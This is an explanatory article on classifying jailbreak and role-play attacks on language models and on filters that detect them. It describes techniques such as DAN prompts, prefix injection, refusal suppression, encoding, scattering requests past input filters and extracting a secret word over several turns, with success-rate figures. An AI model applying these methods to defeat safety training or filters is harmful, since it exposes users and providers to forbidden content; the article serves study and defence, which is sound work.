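# Classifying jailbreak and role-play attacks on language models, and detecting them in one message or across a conversation

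## What jailbreaks are and where filters look for them

A jailbreak is input written to make a language model produce content, or take actions, that its provider's rules forbid. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Providers publish these rules (no help with making weapons, for example) and train their models to refuse requests that break them. The large providers also run separate filters around the model, because some people who try to defeat the training succeed.

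The role-play attack is one of the oldest kinds of jailbreak. It asks the model to speak as a character or to answer inside a fictional or pretended setting. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists asking the model to play an unconstrained agent among the simple early tricks that got past the safety policies of GPT-3.5-Turbo, one of the first ChatGPT models. Attackers have since added many other technique families, or groups of attacks that work by the same mechanism.

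### Plain harmful requests and prompt injection

Xu and colleagues define a jailbreak prompt as a rewritten version of a harmful prompt $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the model would normally refuse. The attacker applies a rewriting $T$ to get the jailbreak prompt $P_j = T(P_{\text{harm}})$, and the model $M$ answers with $R = M(P_j)$. A judge (a person, a program or another model) then decides whether $R$ fulfils the intent of $P_{\text{harm}}$. A plain harmful request is not a jailbreak, because it involves no rewriting.

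The judge in this scheme compares the answer with the original request and does not use the rewritten prompt $P_j$, because the rewriting may have hidden the intent. That works in a laboratory, where the attacker's goal is known, but someone labeling real logs has only the rewritten prompt and the answer, and must guess the goal. The formula fits an attack spread over several messages only if we treat the whole series as a single prompt.

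A policy violation is a model output or action that breaks the provider's rules. If the model refuses a jailbreak attempt, no violation has occurred. A model can also commit a violation without a jailbreak, by answering a plain harmful request that it should have refused. Logs can therefore contain many jailbreak attempts but very few violations, or the reverse.

From here on, prompt injection means instructions planted in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. It differs from a jailbreak mainly in who attacks whom. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classes a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's main user. In what NIST calls indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the main user is often the victim.

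Usage varies a good deal. NIST also uses the term "direct" prompt injection, in which users give instructions that conflict with those of the application's designer. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025), an entry in a software-security foundation's list of risks, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. According to SC Media, a security trade publication, OWASP's definition of prompt injection has widened since 2023. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats the two as steps of one attack. Injection gets the attacker's instructions in front of the model, jailbreaking removes the model's restraint, and a single planted text may do both. The narrow sense is more useful for filtering because the two kinds of text arrive by different routes, and an input filter that reads only user messages will never see an instruction hidden in a web page.

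### Why models refuse, and what they read

A language model is first trained to predict text, using a very large collection of writing. Developers then train it further on examples of good behaviour and reward it for answers that graders prefer, including refusals of forbidden requests. This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse such requests, but no code inside it checks them against the rules.

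NIST sorts hand-written jailbreaks into two groups by how they get past a model's safety training. The first group, which includes role-play, sets safety against another aim of the training, such as following the user's instructions. The second puts the request in a form that the model can interpret but that its safety training hardly covered, such as an unusual encoding.

Refusal is also no longer the only safe response. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe-completions", training that grades whether the answer is safe instead of whether the user's intent is acceptable. A model trained this way may answer a biology question in general terms and leave out details that could be used for harm. The absence of a refusal is therefore weak evidence of a violation, and a judge has to check what the answer contains.

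A turn is one user message and the model's reply. The model keeps no memory between turns. It appears to remember because, for each new message, the software joins the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the earlier messages and replies, and the new message into a single text, which the model continues. Markers in the text show the source of each part. A sentence from the first turn can therefore still affect the tenth reply, and the model's own earlier answers become part of its input.

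The markers give only weak protection. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of language models, reads research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell as confirming that models cannot tell their own privileged text from untrusted user text inside this one sequence.

### The path of one request

Most of the filters around a model are classifiers. A classifier is a program, often a smaller language model, that reads a text and scores how likely it is to be harmful. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the classifier flags the text and the system acts. Filters differ mainly in which text they read and how early they read it.

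The input filter reads the user's message before the model answers, so it can stop a harmful reply before any of it is generated. OpenAI describes a simple version for its image generator, a monitor that checks the input text and images and blocks generation if they break policy. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a milder response to a flagged message, in which the system adds instructions to the system prompt to steer the reply. In both cases, the filter has to predict what the model will say, because it acts before there is a reply to check.

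The model reads the whole conversation next, and can refuse or give a partial answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which covers the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests of a model alone do not show how the deployed system performs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that its own jailbreak tests leave out the production safeguards and so measure one of several layers.

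The output filter reads the model's reply, either in full before the user sees it or piece by piece as the words appear. Checking the full reply first protects better but makes the product slower, while a filter that runs during streaming may cut off a reply the user has already half read. Unlike an input filter, an output filter can judge what the model actually wrote, but it can miss attacks if it reads the reply alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes attackers who got the model to replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so that the reply looked harmless to anyone who had not read the request.

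Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which first checks the incoming prompt and then reads the reply in batches as the model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it. Anthropic had people attack both designs. They found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair of separate input and output filters, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The lower rate is consistent with the idea that reading replies in context helps, but the counts are small. If the two designs were equally weak, we would still expect only three or four of the fifteen vulnerabilities to appear in the exchange classifier's share of the queries. The designs also guarded different models, though Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little.

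A conversation-level detector judges the accumulated turns together. It can run after each turn, in time to stop the next reply, or once the conversation is over. An exchange classifier that receives the full conversation is already partly a conversation-level detector. Reading the whole conversation helps in cases like the OpenAI system card's tests on self-harm and violence, where typically no single message shows harmful intent but the conversation as a whole can make it clear. Unless the system stores and reuses earlier computation, running the detector after every turn of a 20-turn conversation means processing 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 turns' worth of text, while a filter on single turns processes 20.

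Account review covers the most activity and happens last. Anthropic has used it to monitor models that operate a computer. Software summarises individual interactions, then summarises those summaries to identify users whose activity looks harmful, and people review the cases before any penalty. This method can reveal misuse that looks like a violation only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign made up of unremarkable posts. Review comes too late to stop an answer, but it can end a user's access. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks*, a high-confidence violation blocks that user's identifier from the company's models. Review can also make the earlier layers stricter. For example, OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it rates as higher risk.

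How much an account review can reveal depends on who holds the records. A company that builds its product on Claude can choose to send Anthropic user IDs, which help Anthropic identify more precisely who committed a violation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes a newer arrangement, worked out with large banks, that lets customers keep the activity data used for misuse detection in their own storage, under their own encryption keys.

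### One secret, asked for in two ways

A filter that reads one message can catch only what is evident in that message. For example, suppose the operator of a harmless game gives the model a secret word and forbids it to reveal the word to players in any way.

If a player asks for the word outright, even a crude input filter can recognise the forbidden request. Asking the model to answer as a character who reads the word aloud is a role-play attack, but it is still single-turn because one message contains everything a filter needs.

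A multi-turn attack spreads its purpose over several turns. For example, a player trying to learn a secret word asks whether it names a living thing, then whether it has more than six letters, then whether it comes before M in the dictionary. Each yes or no answer can at best halve the list of candidates. At that rate, one answer leaves 2,048 of 4,096 words, while twelve leave only one, because $2^{12} = 4096$.

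The twelve questions look ordinary to the input filter, and an output filter also fails. NIST describes a common defence for secret prompts that compares the model's output with the secret text, looking for a particular word or shared runs of words. Here the comparison finds nothing because the hidden word never appears in any reply. A detector with all twelve questions and answers has enough information to work out the word by elimination, as the player does.

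It may also raise a false alarm. In a game whose operator wants people to guess, an honest player sends the same twelve questions, so whether they are an attack depends only on the operator's rule.

A filter can miss an attack even when a single message contains all of it. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers got past input filters by scattering the pieces of a request through a long, otherwise innocent text for the model to reassemble. Such attacks often became detectable only once the model had begun to reply.

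### Counting hits, false alarms and successes

Three rates measure how well attacks and detectors work. Recall is the fraction of attacks that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the fraction of harmless messages or conversations that it flags. The attack success rate is the fraction of attack attempts, or of the goals attackers pursue, that end in a policy violation. The invented counts below are for 10,000 conversations, 100 of them attacks, in a system that blocks whatever its detector flags.

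| | Flagged and blocked | Not flagged, no violation | Not flagged, violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack attempts | 80 | 14 | 6 | 100 |
| Harmless conversations | 99 | 9,801 | 0 | 9,900 |

Recall is 80/100, or 80%, and the false-positive rate is 99/9,900, or 1%. More than half of the 179 flags still fall on harmless conversations, because these far outnumber attacks. The attack success rate is 6/100, or 6%, because the model refused 14 of the 20 attacks that the detector missed.

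That 6% is the success rate per attempt. Suppose the 100 attempts pursued 20 different goals, with five attempts at each, and the six successes fell on five of the goals. The success rate per goal would then be 5/20, or 25%, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per attempt or per goal.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first such system cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, blocking 95% of the attacks that would have got past the model alone. That 95% is not recall, which would also count the attacks that the model would have refused without the system.

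Anthropic reports false positives on 0.38% of harmless queries with the first system and 0.05%, or one in 2,000, with its successor. Cunningham and colleagues present the same two numbers as shares of all production traffic, including any attacks. If attacks are rare, the two readings are nearly the same, and the share of all traffic will, if anything, slightly overstate the false-positive rate.

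Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. At 6% per attempt, the chance over ten attempts is about 46%. This formula is only a rough guide because real attackers learn from each refusal, so their attempts are not independent. OpenAI therefore lets attackers adapt in its multi-turn tests. It reports results by the number of attempts allowed and credits the model only if it withstands all of them.

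## Choosing a classification scheme

A label on a jailbreak can record the harm the attacker wanted, how the attacker made the prompt, which weakness in the model's training the attack exploited, what mechanism it relied on, or how many turns it took. Published schemes differ mainly in which of these they cover, and many mix several. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared 44 taxonomies, standards and sets of labels for jailbreaks and prompt injections. Of the 1,488 categories it collected, 779 at least partly described how attackers build the text of an attack, and no two schemes divided that subject in the same way. The other 709 covered subjects such as the attacker's goal or how the text reached the model.

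### What moderators, trainers and auditors need

For a moderator deciding what to do about a conversation or an account, the most useful label is the harm the user sought and whether the model supplied it, because providers write their rules by type of harm. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) merged the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft into 16 violation categories and assembled ten forbidden questions for each. An attacker can put any of these questions inside the same role-play prompt, so a harm label doesn't show which technique the attacker used.

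A model trainer wants to know why the model complied with an attack, because the fix depends on the cause. If safety training never covered requests in a particular encoding, the trainer can add examples. If the model complied because its training also rewards following instructions, the trainer may have to change the relative weight of safety and following instructions in training.

An auditor checking whether a system's tests covered the ways people attack it needs labels for each attack's mechanism, production method and number of turns. Damianakis and Psounis sorted prompt injections into six classes by mechanism and found that four common benchmarks for AI agent defences (AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDyn) each covered only two to four of these classes. None contained an attack built on a role or a fictional scenario, so a good score on these benchmarks is not evidence that a system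 resists role-play attacks.

In a sample of 4,000 attack templates from a competition where people could adapt to the defences of a simulated email assistant, 69% used obfuscation, compared with only 5% of templates from ordinary benchmarks. The competition had a single kind of target, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere. An auditor still has good reason to ask for a breakdown by attack mechanism before trusting an overall score.

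The number of turns matters most to whoever runs the filters, because it helps determine which filter had a chance of seeing the attack.

### Two weaknesses in safety training

NIST sorts hand-written jailbreaks into two groups. These match two weaknesses that *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed earlier: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives correspond to NIST's first group, in which the prompt sets safety against the model's training to follow instructions and predict text. In prefix injection attacks, for example, the attacker asks for a reply that opens with an agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model tends to follow it. A refusal is then unlikely, because few texts in the training data follow an agreeable opening with a refusal.

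Wei and colleagues tested whether the phrase itself mattered by replacing it with a plain greeting, and GPT-4 stopped producing the harmful content. They also tested refusal suppression, in which the attacker forbids the usual wording of a refusal. When they reversed those rules, the model produced no restricted behaviour on any request in the dataset.

Mismatched generalisation corresponds to NIST's second group, which covers requests in unfamiliar forms such as encodings. It arises because pretraining, the first stage of training, uses a much larger and more varied set of text than safety training does. In the experiments, encoding the request mattered more than asking for an encoded reply, though doing both worked best.

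Attacks designed around the two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the requests tested, across GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and an older OpenAI model. They succeeded on all 32 requests adapted from the developers' red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. The models are long out of date, so the success rates are weak evidence about current ones. The checks are more lasting evidence, because they showed that changing one part of an attack removed its effect.

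Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not by itself fix either weakness. The conflict between objectives comes from what training rewards, and a larger model has more abilities for safety training to cover. Newer models refuse more jailbreaks in their makers' tests, as OpenAI's figures for Astra show. But developers have changed their safety training as well as the size of their models, so these results don't settle the argument.

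Later work has tried to extend these two ideas. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes tests of compound attacks, based on the hypothesis that a model may resist several techniques separately but fail when they are combined. The combination would then be unfamiliar to the model even though safety training had covered each technique.

Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, added a third weakness and described all three as regions of the training data. Let $S$ be the pretraining text, and let $H$ and $X$ be the helpful and the harmful responses in the examples that teach the model what people prefer. A response can be both helpful and harmful, so the two sets overlap. The three weaknesses then lie in different places:

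- Competing objectives lie in the overlap, $H \cap X$, where the model may put helpfulness first.
- Mismatched generalisation lies in the part of $S$ that the preference examples do not reach, roughly $S \setminus (H \cup X)$.
- Lack of robustness lies inside $X$, in places where there are too few examples, so that a small change to the wording can be enough to get a harmful reply.

They also have a fourth category for mixed attacks that exploit more than one weakness. Of the ten mixed text attacks they list, two exploit all three weaknesses.

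The taxonomy divides mismatched generalisation into input and output mismatches. In an input mismatch, the user's message is unfamiliar to the model, and a filter can act before or after the model replies. In an output mismatch, the attacker interferes with the reply, for example by writing its first words or changing the settings that control how the model picks words. An input filter offers little protection against this because the message may be ordinary. The provider has to deny users that kind of access, which is impossible once the model's weights are public.

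The new boundary between mismatched generalisation and lack of robustness is hard to apply. Wei and colleagues count altered characters and substituted synonyms as mismatched generalisation, while Peláez-González and colleagues put typos, synonyms and paraphrases under lack of robustness. The difference depends on whether safety training covered such inputs thinly or not at all. Someone with the training data could investigate that, but an outside labeller who has only the conversation would have to guess.

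### How attackers make their prompts

The main scheme in *JailbreakRadar* concerns production. Chu and colleagues first ask whether the attacker changed the forbidden question at all, and then how the attacker produced the new version. This gives six categories, into which they sorted 17 attacks:

- Human-based attacks reuse jailbreak prompts that people have posted online.
- Obfuscation-based attacks disguise the question, for example with an encoding, a rarely used language or harmless-looking synonyms.
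- Heuristic-based attacks search automatically, using random changes or a genetic algorithm, and usually start from a jailbreak that a person wrote.
- Feedback-based attacks revise the prompt in a direction suggested by the last attempt, using a score or the model's internal gradients.
- Fine-tuning-based attacks use a second language model that the attacker has trained to write jailbreaks.
- Generation-parameter-based attacks leave the question alone and change the settings that control the model's choice of words.

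The last category involves no rewriting, so it falls outside the definition of a jailbreak prompt that Xu and colleagues use.

These categories can help an auditor judge whether a defence will last. Chu and colleagues found that the PromptGuard filter could cut the success rate of one heuristic-based attack to 0%. Two feedback-based attacks, PAIR and TAP, still succeeded on more than 15% of the forbidden questions with eight defences running together. Their explanation is that attacks derived from the same few human-written prompts resemble one another, while feedback-based attacks produce varied and natural text. A defence tested only on prompts copied from the internet could therefore look much stronger than it is.

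The scheme is harder to use on logs. Five of the categories describe how an attack is created, but obfuscation describes the text, and an automatic search could also produce obfuscated text. A role-play prompt can be a human-based attack, the starting point of a heuristic search, or the output of a trained attack model. The log usually contains only the resulting message, so a labeller often cannot tell which of these it was.

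### Grouping attacks by mechanism

Schemes based on mechanism classify a prompt mostly by what it asks the model to do, so a labeller can apply them without knowing how it was produced. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) developed an early one in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, using 78 prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website. It has ten patterns in three types. Pretending changes the conversation's setting but keeps the original question. Attention shifting replaces the question with another task, such as continuing a text. Privilege escalation tries to remove the model's restrictions directly.

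Two years later, *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) combined this scheme with several others. The researchers refined the result using conversations in which students attacked an Italian language model. Their taxonomy has seven families, each divided into techniques, some of which are divided further. The table defines the families and places each of the ten older patterns in the family it fits best.

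| Sapienza family | What the attacker does | Patterns from Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation attacks and fictional scenarios | Asks the model to take on a role, or puts the request in a fictional or seemingly low-risk setting | Character role play, research experiment, superior model |
| Privilege escalation | Claims that the model is running in a special mode or has lost its restrictions | Sudo mode, simulate jailbreaking |
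| Persuasion | Uses social influence, such as an emotional appeal, a claim of authority or false urgency | None |
| Cognitive overload and attention misalignment | Hides the request inside a complicated or distracting task | Logical reasoning, program execution |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Changes the surface form of the request, for example with misspellings, a code or a little-used language | Translation |
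| Goal-conflicting attacks | Gives the model another goal or instruction that conflicts with its safety rules | Assumed responsibility, text continuation |
| Data poisoning attacks | Fills the conversation with bad examples, false premises or gradually escalating requests | None |

The last family's name can be misleading, because "data poisoning" usually means tampering with a model's training data, while these attacks change only the conversation.

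Giarrusso and colleagues match Liu's pretending type to their impersonation family, and his privilege escalation type to their family of the same name, but some patterns within those types belong elsewhere. Assumed responsibility, which pushes the model to answer on its own judgement, is a form of pretending in Liu's scheme, but the Sapienza taxonomy puts a nearly identical technique among the goal-conflicting attacks. Converting all old "pretending" labels into "impersonation" labels will therefore misplace some attacks. The superior model pattern, which invokes a more powerful AI, was a form of privilege escalation in Liu's scheme but now fits best under role-play as a superior AI.

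A few of the other placements are uncertain. Giarrusso and colleagues acknowledge that text continuation overlaps with cognitive overload. The translation pattern could refer to a translation task or to a request written in another language, and Damianakis and Psounis put these two in separate classes.

The older scheme also separates prompts poorly at its top level. Liu and colleagues found pretending in 76 of their 78 prompts (97.44%), so that label is of little use for telling attacks apart. The sample came from one website in early 2023, and its mix of techniques may have been unusual.

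### The vocabulary of the standards bodies

Organisations that report incidents often need the terms of a recognised standard. Damianakis and Psounis include three in their comparison: NIST's 2025 taxonomy, OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection, and the 2026 version of ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US research organisation MITRE. By their account, NIST organises attacks by the attacker's objective and capabilities. ATLAS uses tactics (what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage) and techniques (how). OWASP's entry, which follows the 2025 edition, covers how an attack arrives and spreads and how the attacker encodes it.

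In one comparison, the ATLAS, NIST and OWASP schemes share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect attacks. ATLAS has a category for text that imitates a trusted source, such as a forged system message, but NIST and OWASP do not. The comparison also found no category in the OWASP entry for persuasion or for role-play and fiction, although NIST names role-play. An organisation that wants to count role-play attacks therefore needs a separate technique label, whichever standard it reports under.

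### Overlaps between categories

Attackers often combine techniques, so a scheme needs a rule for attacks that fit more than one category. Xu and colleagues assign each attack to one of seven types by its "dominant mechanism", but their types mix several kinds of information. One covers attacks that use another language model to write prompts, one covers attacks over several turns, and one covers human strategies such as persuasion and persona appeals. If an attacker's language model conducts a persuasive conversation over ten turns, all three types fit, and a labeller has to decide which is dominant.

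A category for combinations avoids that decision but loses information, because nobody can count an attack labelled only "hybrid" as role-play without going back to the text. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), a study of prompts from websites and forums, has five categories and an entry called "hybrid strategies". The mixed category of Peláez-González and colleagues has the same drawback.

The remaining option is to allow several labels, as Liu et al. and Giarrusso et al. do, but then percentages no longer add up to 100. In the Sapienza data, for example, the seven families appear 2,296 times in 1,364 conversations.

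Damianakis and Psounis make multiple labels more precise by attaching each to a specific span of text. Their six classes correspond to six things an attacker can change while keeping the request the same: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason to comply, the situation, and the form of the reply. Giving the model a persona changes the situation, while claiming a role for oneself gives the model a reason to comply. Annotators can apply rules like this using only the text. The scheme covers text that overrides the instructions of an application or its user, but not jailbreaks aimed only at a model's safety training, so it would need new testing before anyone relied on it to classify those.

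Schemes with clear rules can still classify the same attack differently. Under these rules, an attacker who claims to need an answer for research is giving a reason to comply. Giarrusso and colleagues put research settings in the impersonation family, while *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* treats such claims as competing objectives. Estimates of how common role-play is therefore depend on the scheme and on how broadly the labeller defines role-play.

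### Would two annotators agree?

Little has been published on how often annotators agree when they classify the same prompts. In the 2023 ChatGPT study, three authors classified the prompts independently, discussed their differences, revised the categories and classified everything again until they reached a consensus. This is a sensible way to build a scheme, but it does not test whether people who did not help build it could apply it. Giarrusso and colleagues annotated their conversations by hand and report no agreement rate in their description of the method.

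Damianakis and Psounis do report a figure. A language model labelled their records, and the first author labelled 300 of them without seeing its answers. Agreement was 0.97 for the six classes and 0.92 for the more detailed techniques. The measure, called micro-F1, is

$$\frac{2c}{a+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of labels that the two annotators gave and $c$ is the number they shared. Identical labels give a score of 1.

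There are two reasons to be careful with these scores. The only human annotator helped design the scheme, so the result does not show how well two newcomers would agree. The class for manipulating the instruction also appears in about 99% of the templates, which makes agreement on it almost automatic. If two annotators each gave the same 100 attacks this common label and one other, but agreed on the other label only half the time, they would share 150 labels out of 200 each, for a score of $300/400 = 0.75$. Agreement may well be good for every class, but the overall score cannot show it.

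Some evidence suggests that naming the techniques in an attack is harder than noticing the attack. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 their taxonomy and the user messages from 91 successful attacks, and it identified 78% of the attacks as jailbreak attempts. When they asked it to name the techniques, it found on average only 26% of the families that human annotators had marked, even though it was now given the whole conversation except the final reply. Without the taxonomy, the figures were 66% and 22%.

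The naming task was somewhat unfair because it asked which techniques were likely to make the model comply in the next turn, while the human labels covered the conversation more broadly. Newer models may also do better. Still, the gap is large enough that a team planning to label its logs automatically should first compare the automatic labels with human ones for each family.

### Where a new technique goes

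Many-shot jailbreaking fills a prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, and the schemes classify it differently. Giarrusso and colleagues put it under data poisoning because it manipulates the context. Peláez-González and colleagues classify it as an attack that exploits competing objectives. Damianakis and Psounis treat the examples as forged conversation turns, so they group it with other attacks that fake the source of a text.

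Unusually, the same two researchers state conditions for adding a class. The new attack must work through a mechanism that no existing class covers, and it must not be possible to describe it as a technique within one of those classes. It must also appear in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and it must need its own defence. An attack that fails the first or second condition becomes a technique or a subtype. This keeps the top level stable, so counts from different years remain comparable.

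They report that none of the 1,488 older categories required a seventh class. This gives the scheme only limited support, because their rules assign any attack that passes no other test to the instruction-manipulation class, so a new kind of attack would never require a seventh class. A labelling team can guard against this by adding an "unclassified" label and regularly reviewing those cases for attacks that work in the same way.

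### One attack under four schemes

Suppose a player in the secret-word game writes a single message by hand. It asks the model to answer as a character, gives an emotional reason for wanting the word, and puts part of the request in a simple code. The table shows how four schemes would label this message. It also shows how they would label the attack if the player instead built it up over several turns, or used a program to search for a better version by randomly changing the wording.

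| Scheme | Single message | Built up over several turns | Reworded by automatic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Obfuscation-based | Obfuscation-based | Heuristic-based |
| Peláez-González and colleagues | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Impersonation, persuasion, encoding | The same three and data poisoning | Impersonation, persuasion, encoding |
| Xu and colleagues | Strategy-based | Multi-round-based | Template-based |

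Some of these labels require judgement. Chu and colleagues classified a combination of encoding and other techniques as obfuscation, so the single message probably belongs in that category too. In Xu and colleagues' scheme, a labeller who thought the encoding contributed most to the attack would choose "flaw-based", the type for attacks on specific weaknesses such as poor handling of unusual languages.

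All three versions ask the model to play a character, but only the Sapienza labels show it. A team that stored only "multi-round-based" or "mixed" could not later work out how many of its attacks involved role-play. It is safer to keep separate fields for the harm sought, the mechanism families, the production method, the number of turns and the outcome, and to allow more than one family per attack. The team will often have to enter "unknown" for the production method.

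## Labelling role-play and persona attacks

Labelling attacks by mechanism puts very different messages in the role-play family. One attacker asks the model to be a ruthless spy, while another says the answer is for a university seminar. Subtypes distinguish these requests. Annotators also need a way to decide whether a role matters to the attack, because many harmless prompts contain one.

### Four subtypes

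Most role-play attacks take one of four forms, and attackers often combine them:

- Defined character: the attacker asks the model to speak as a particular person, real or invented, often with traits such as rudeness or a lack of scruples.
- Imagined unrestricted AI: the attacker asks the model to speak as another AI, or as another version of itself, that has no rules.
- Fictional story: the attacker puts the request inside a story or an invented world.
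- Professional or research context: the attacker presents the request as part of something respectable, such as a study or a training course. The model may keep its own voice.

*Don't Listen To Me* divides the unrestricted-AI type into three patterns. In the superior pattern, the model simulates a version of itself with extra privileges. In the opposite pattern, it simulates a version that behaves in reverse and is supposed to provide whatever the model would normally refuse. In the alternate pattern, it imitates a different AI whose abilities the attacker has made up.

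That study puts the three patterns in a category called "virtual AI simulation", separate from its "role play" category, which covers characters and imagined scenarios. Giarrusso and colleagues put all three under role play. Anyone comparing counts from the two schemes has to add the first study's counts for these two categories.

The superior pattern is close to privilege escalation, in which an attacker claims that the model has lost its restrictions. The examples from Giarrusso and colleagues suggest a workable boundary. Asking the model to simulate an amoral chatbot is role-play, while telling it that it is already running in a developer mode is privilege escalation. An attack that does both should get both labels.

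The research context fits the role-play category least well, since often neither the user nor the model is playing a role and the user has only given a reason for the request, true or false. If a team gives it a separate label, they can include it in a broad count of role-play and leave it out of a narrow one.

Two coders who applied the categories in *Don't Listen To Me* reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.873. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. This is a good result, although the coders could label a mixed prompt "hybrid" without naming every technique in it.

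### The "Do Anything Now" prompts

The best-known role-play attack asks ChatGPT to become an AI called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". According to *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, an entry in the internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme, a Reddit user posted the first guide on 15 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and another user posted a revision the next day. People noticed that certain words made the model drop the character, and their later versions used harsher, more controlling language. Version 5.0, which Know Your Meme dates to 4 February 2023, added an imaginary system of points and punishments. Three days later, Vice reported two more versions, including a "Simple DAN", and noted that OpenAI appeared to have added filters.

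Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, followed the family through 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. They sorted the prompts by similarity of wording into 131 groups. The group around the original DAN first appears in their data on 8 January 2023, over three weeks after the Reddit post, probably because their prompts from that forum begin only in February. The group last appears in October 2023, and Shen and colleagues suggest that repeated fixes by model providers may have ended its spread.

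A group of more elaborate prompts lasted into November. These prompts averaged 934 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 426 for the original group, and combined the character with other techniques, such as claiming that the model was in developer mode.

OpenAI's fixes seem to have blocked particular wordings more than the technique. Against the ChatGPT version of November 2023, about 71% of the prompts had a success rate below 10%. But when Shen and colleagues changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%.

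DAN prompts also worked on a small model, succeeding in 7 of 22 conversations (31.8%) in the exercise that Giarrusso and colleagues ran with students. With so few conversations, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 16% to 53%, and the result is weak evidence about large commercial models.

"DAN" refers to a series of jailbreak prompts whose versions use different techniques. Early versions relied mainly on the character, and later ones added privilege escalation. Giarrusso and colleagues describe the family as combining fictional framing with goal-conflicting instructions. An annotator should keep "DAN" as a separate tag and label each version by the techniques it uses.

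### Why role-play can weaken refusals

Researchers have tested only some of the common explanations for why role-play attacks work. The competing-objectives explanation is still largely conjecture for these attacks. Training rewards a model for following instructions, and staying in character is an instruction, so playing the part may conflict with refusing. Controlled checks by Wei and colleagues supported this explanation for prompts that dictate the reply's opening words or forbid refusals, but did not isolate the effect of a character.

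Giarrusso and colleagues suggest that the model associates certain roles with unmoderated behaviour. An experiment in *Don't Listen To Me* gives this some support. The researchers took their most effective prompt, a conversation with an amoral AI, and changed one part at a time. Removing every statement that the character was amoral almost halved the success rate. Removing the insistence that it never refuse had a similar effect, while changing the AI's name made little difference. They tested only one prompt, on requests for misinformation.

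Studies of models' internals are evidence against another possibility, that a fictional setting hides the harm from the model. While a model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its internal state at that point. Researchers can average these states over harmful requests, subtract the average over harmless ones and treat the difference as a direction. They can then add or remove that direction while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes.

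Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared two positions in the input to three open models. At the end of the user's request, harmful requests that the model accepted looked like those it refused. At the last token before the reply, they looked like harmless requests it accepted. The model had apparently encoded the harm without refusing. They found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal in this way, although the methods they studied were not specifically role-play. *HARC* (2026) offers the related hypothesis that some jailbreaks suppress refusal whether or not the harm signal is present.

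Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested how role-play affects refusal. They wrote four role-play templates, paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, and gave both to four open models with and without the templates. The models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the harmful requests without a template, depending on the model and benchmark, and 0% to 10.4% with one. The templates may not account for the whole drop, because for three of the models the plain prompts included a standard system message that the role-play prompts lacked.

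To see what had changed inside the models, they let $r$ be the difference between the average states for harmful and harmless requests in plain form, and $\delta$ the same difference inside a role-play template. The share of the original difference that survives is approximately

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

If the difference keeps its direction but halves in size, $\rho$ is 0.5. In the later layers of three models, when role-play had overturned a refusal, $\rho$ was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 just before the reply. When the model still refused, $\rho$ just before the reply was 0.26 to 0.30.

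Adding the missing difference back restored refusal (for every request in some settings), and removing it from plain requests weakened refusal. These states therefore influence refusal as well as correlating with it. However, the edits are imprecise. One that reversed a scenario's effect also raised refusal of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in one model and 87.4 in another.

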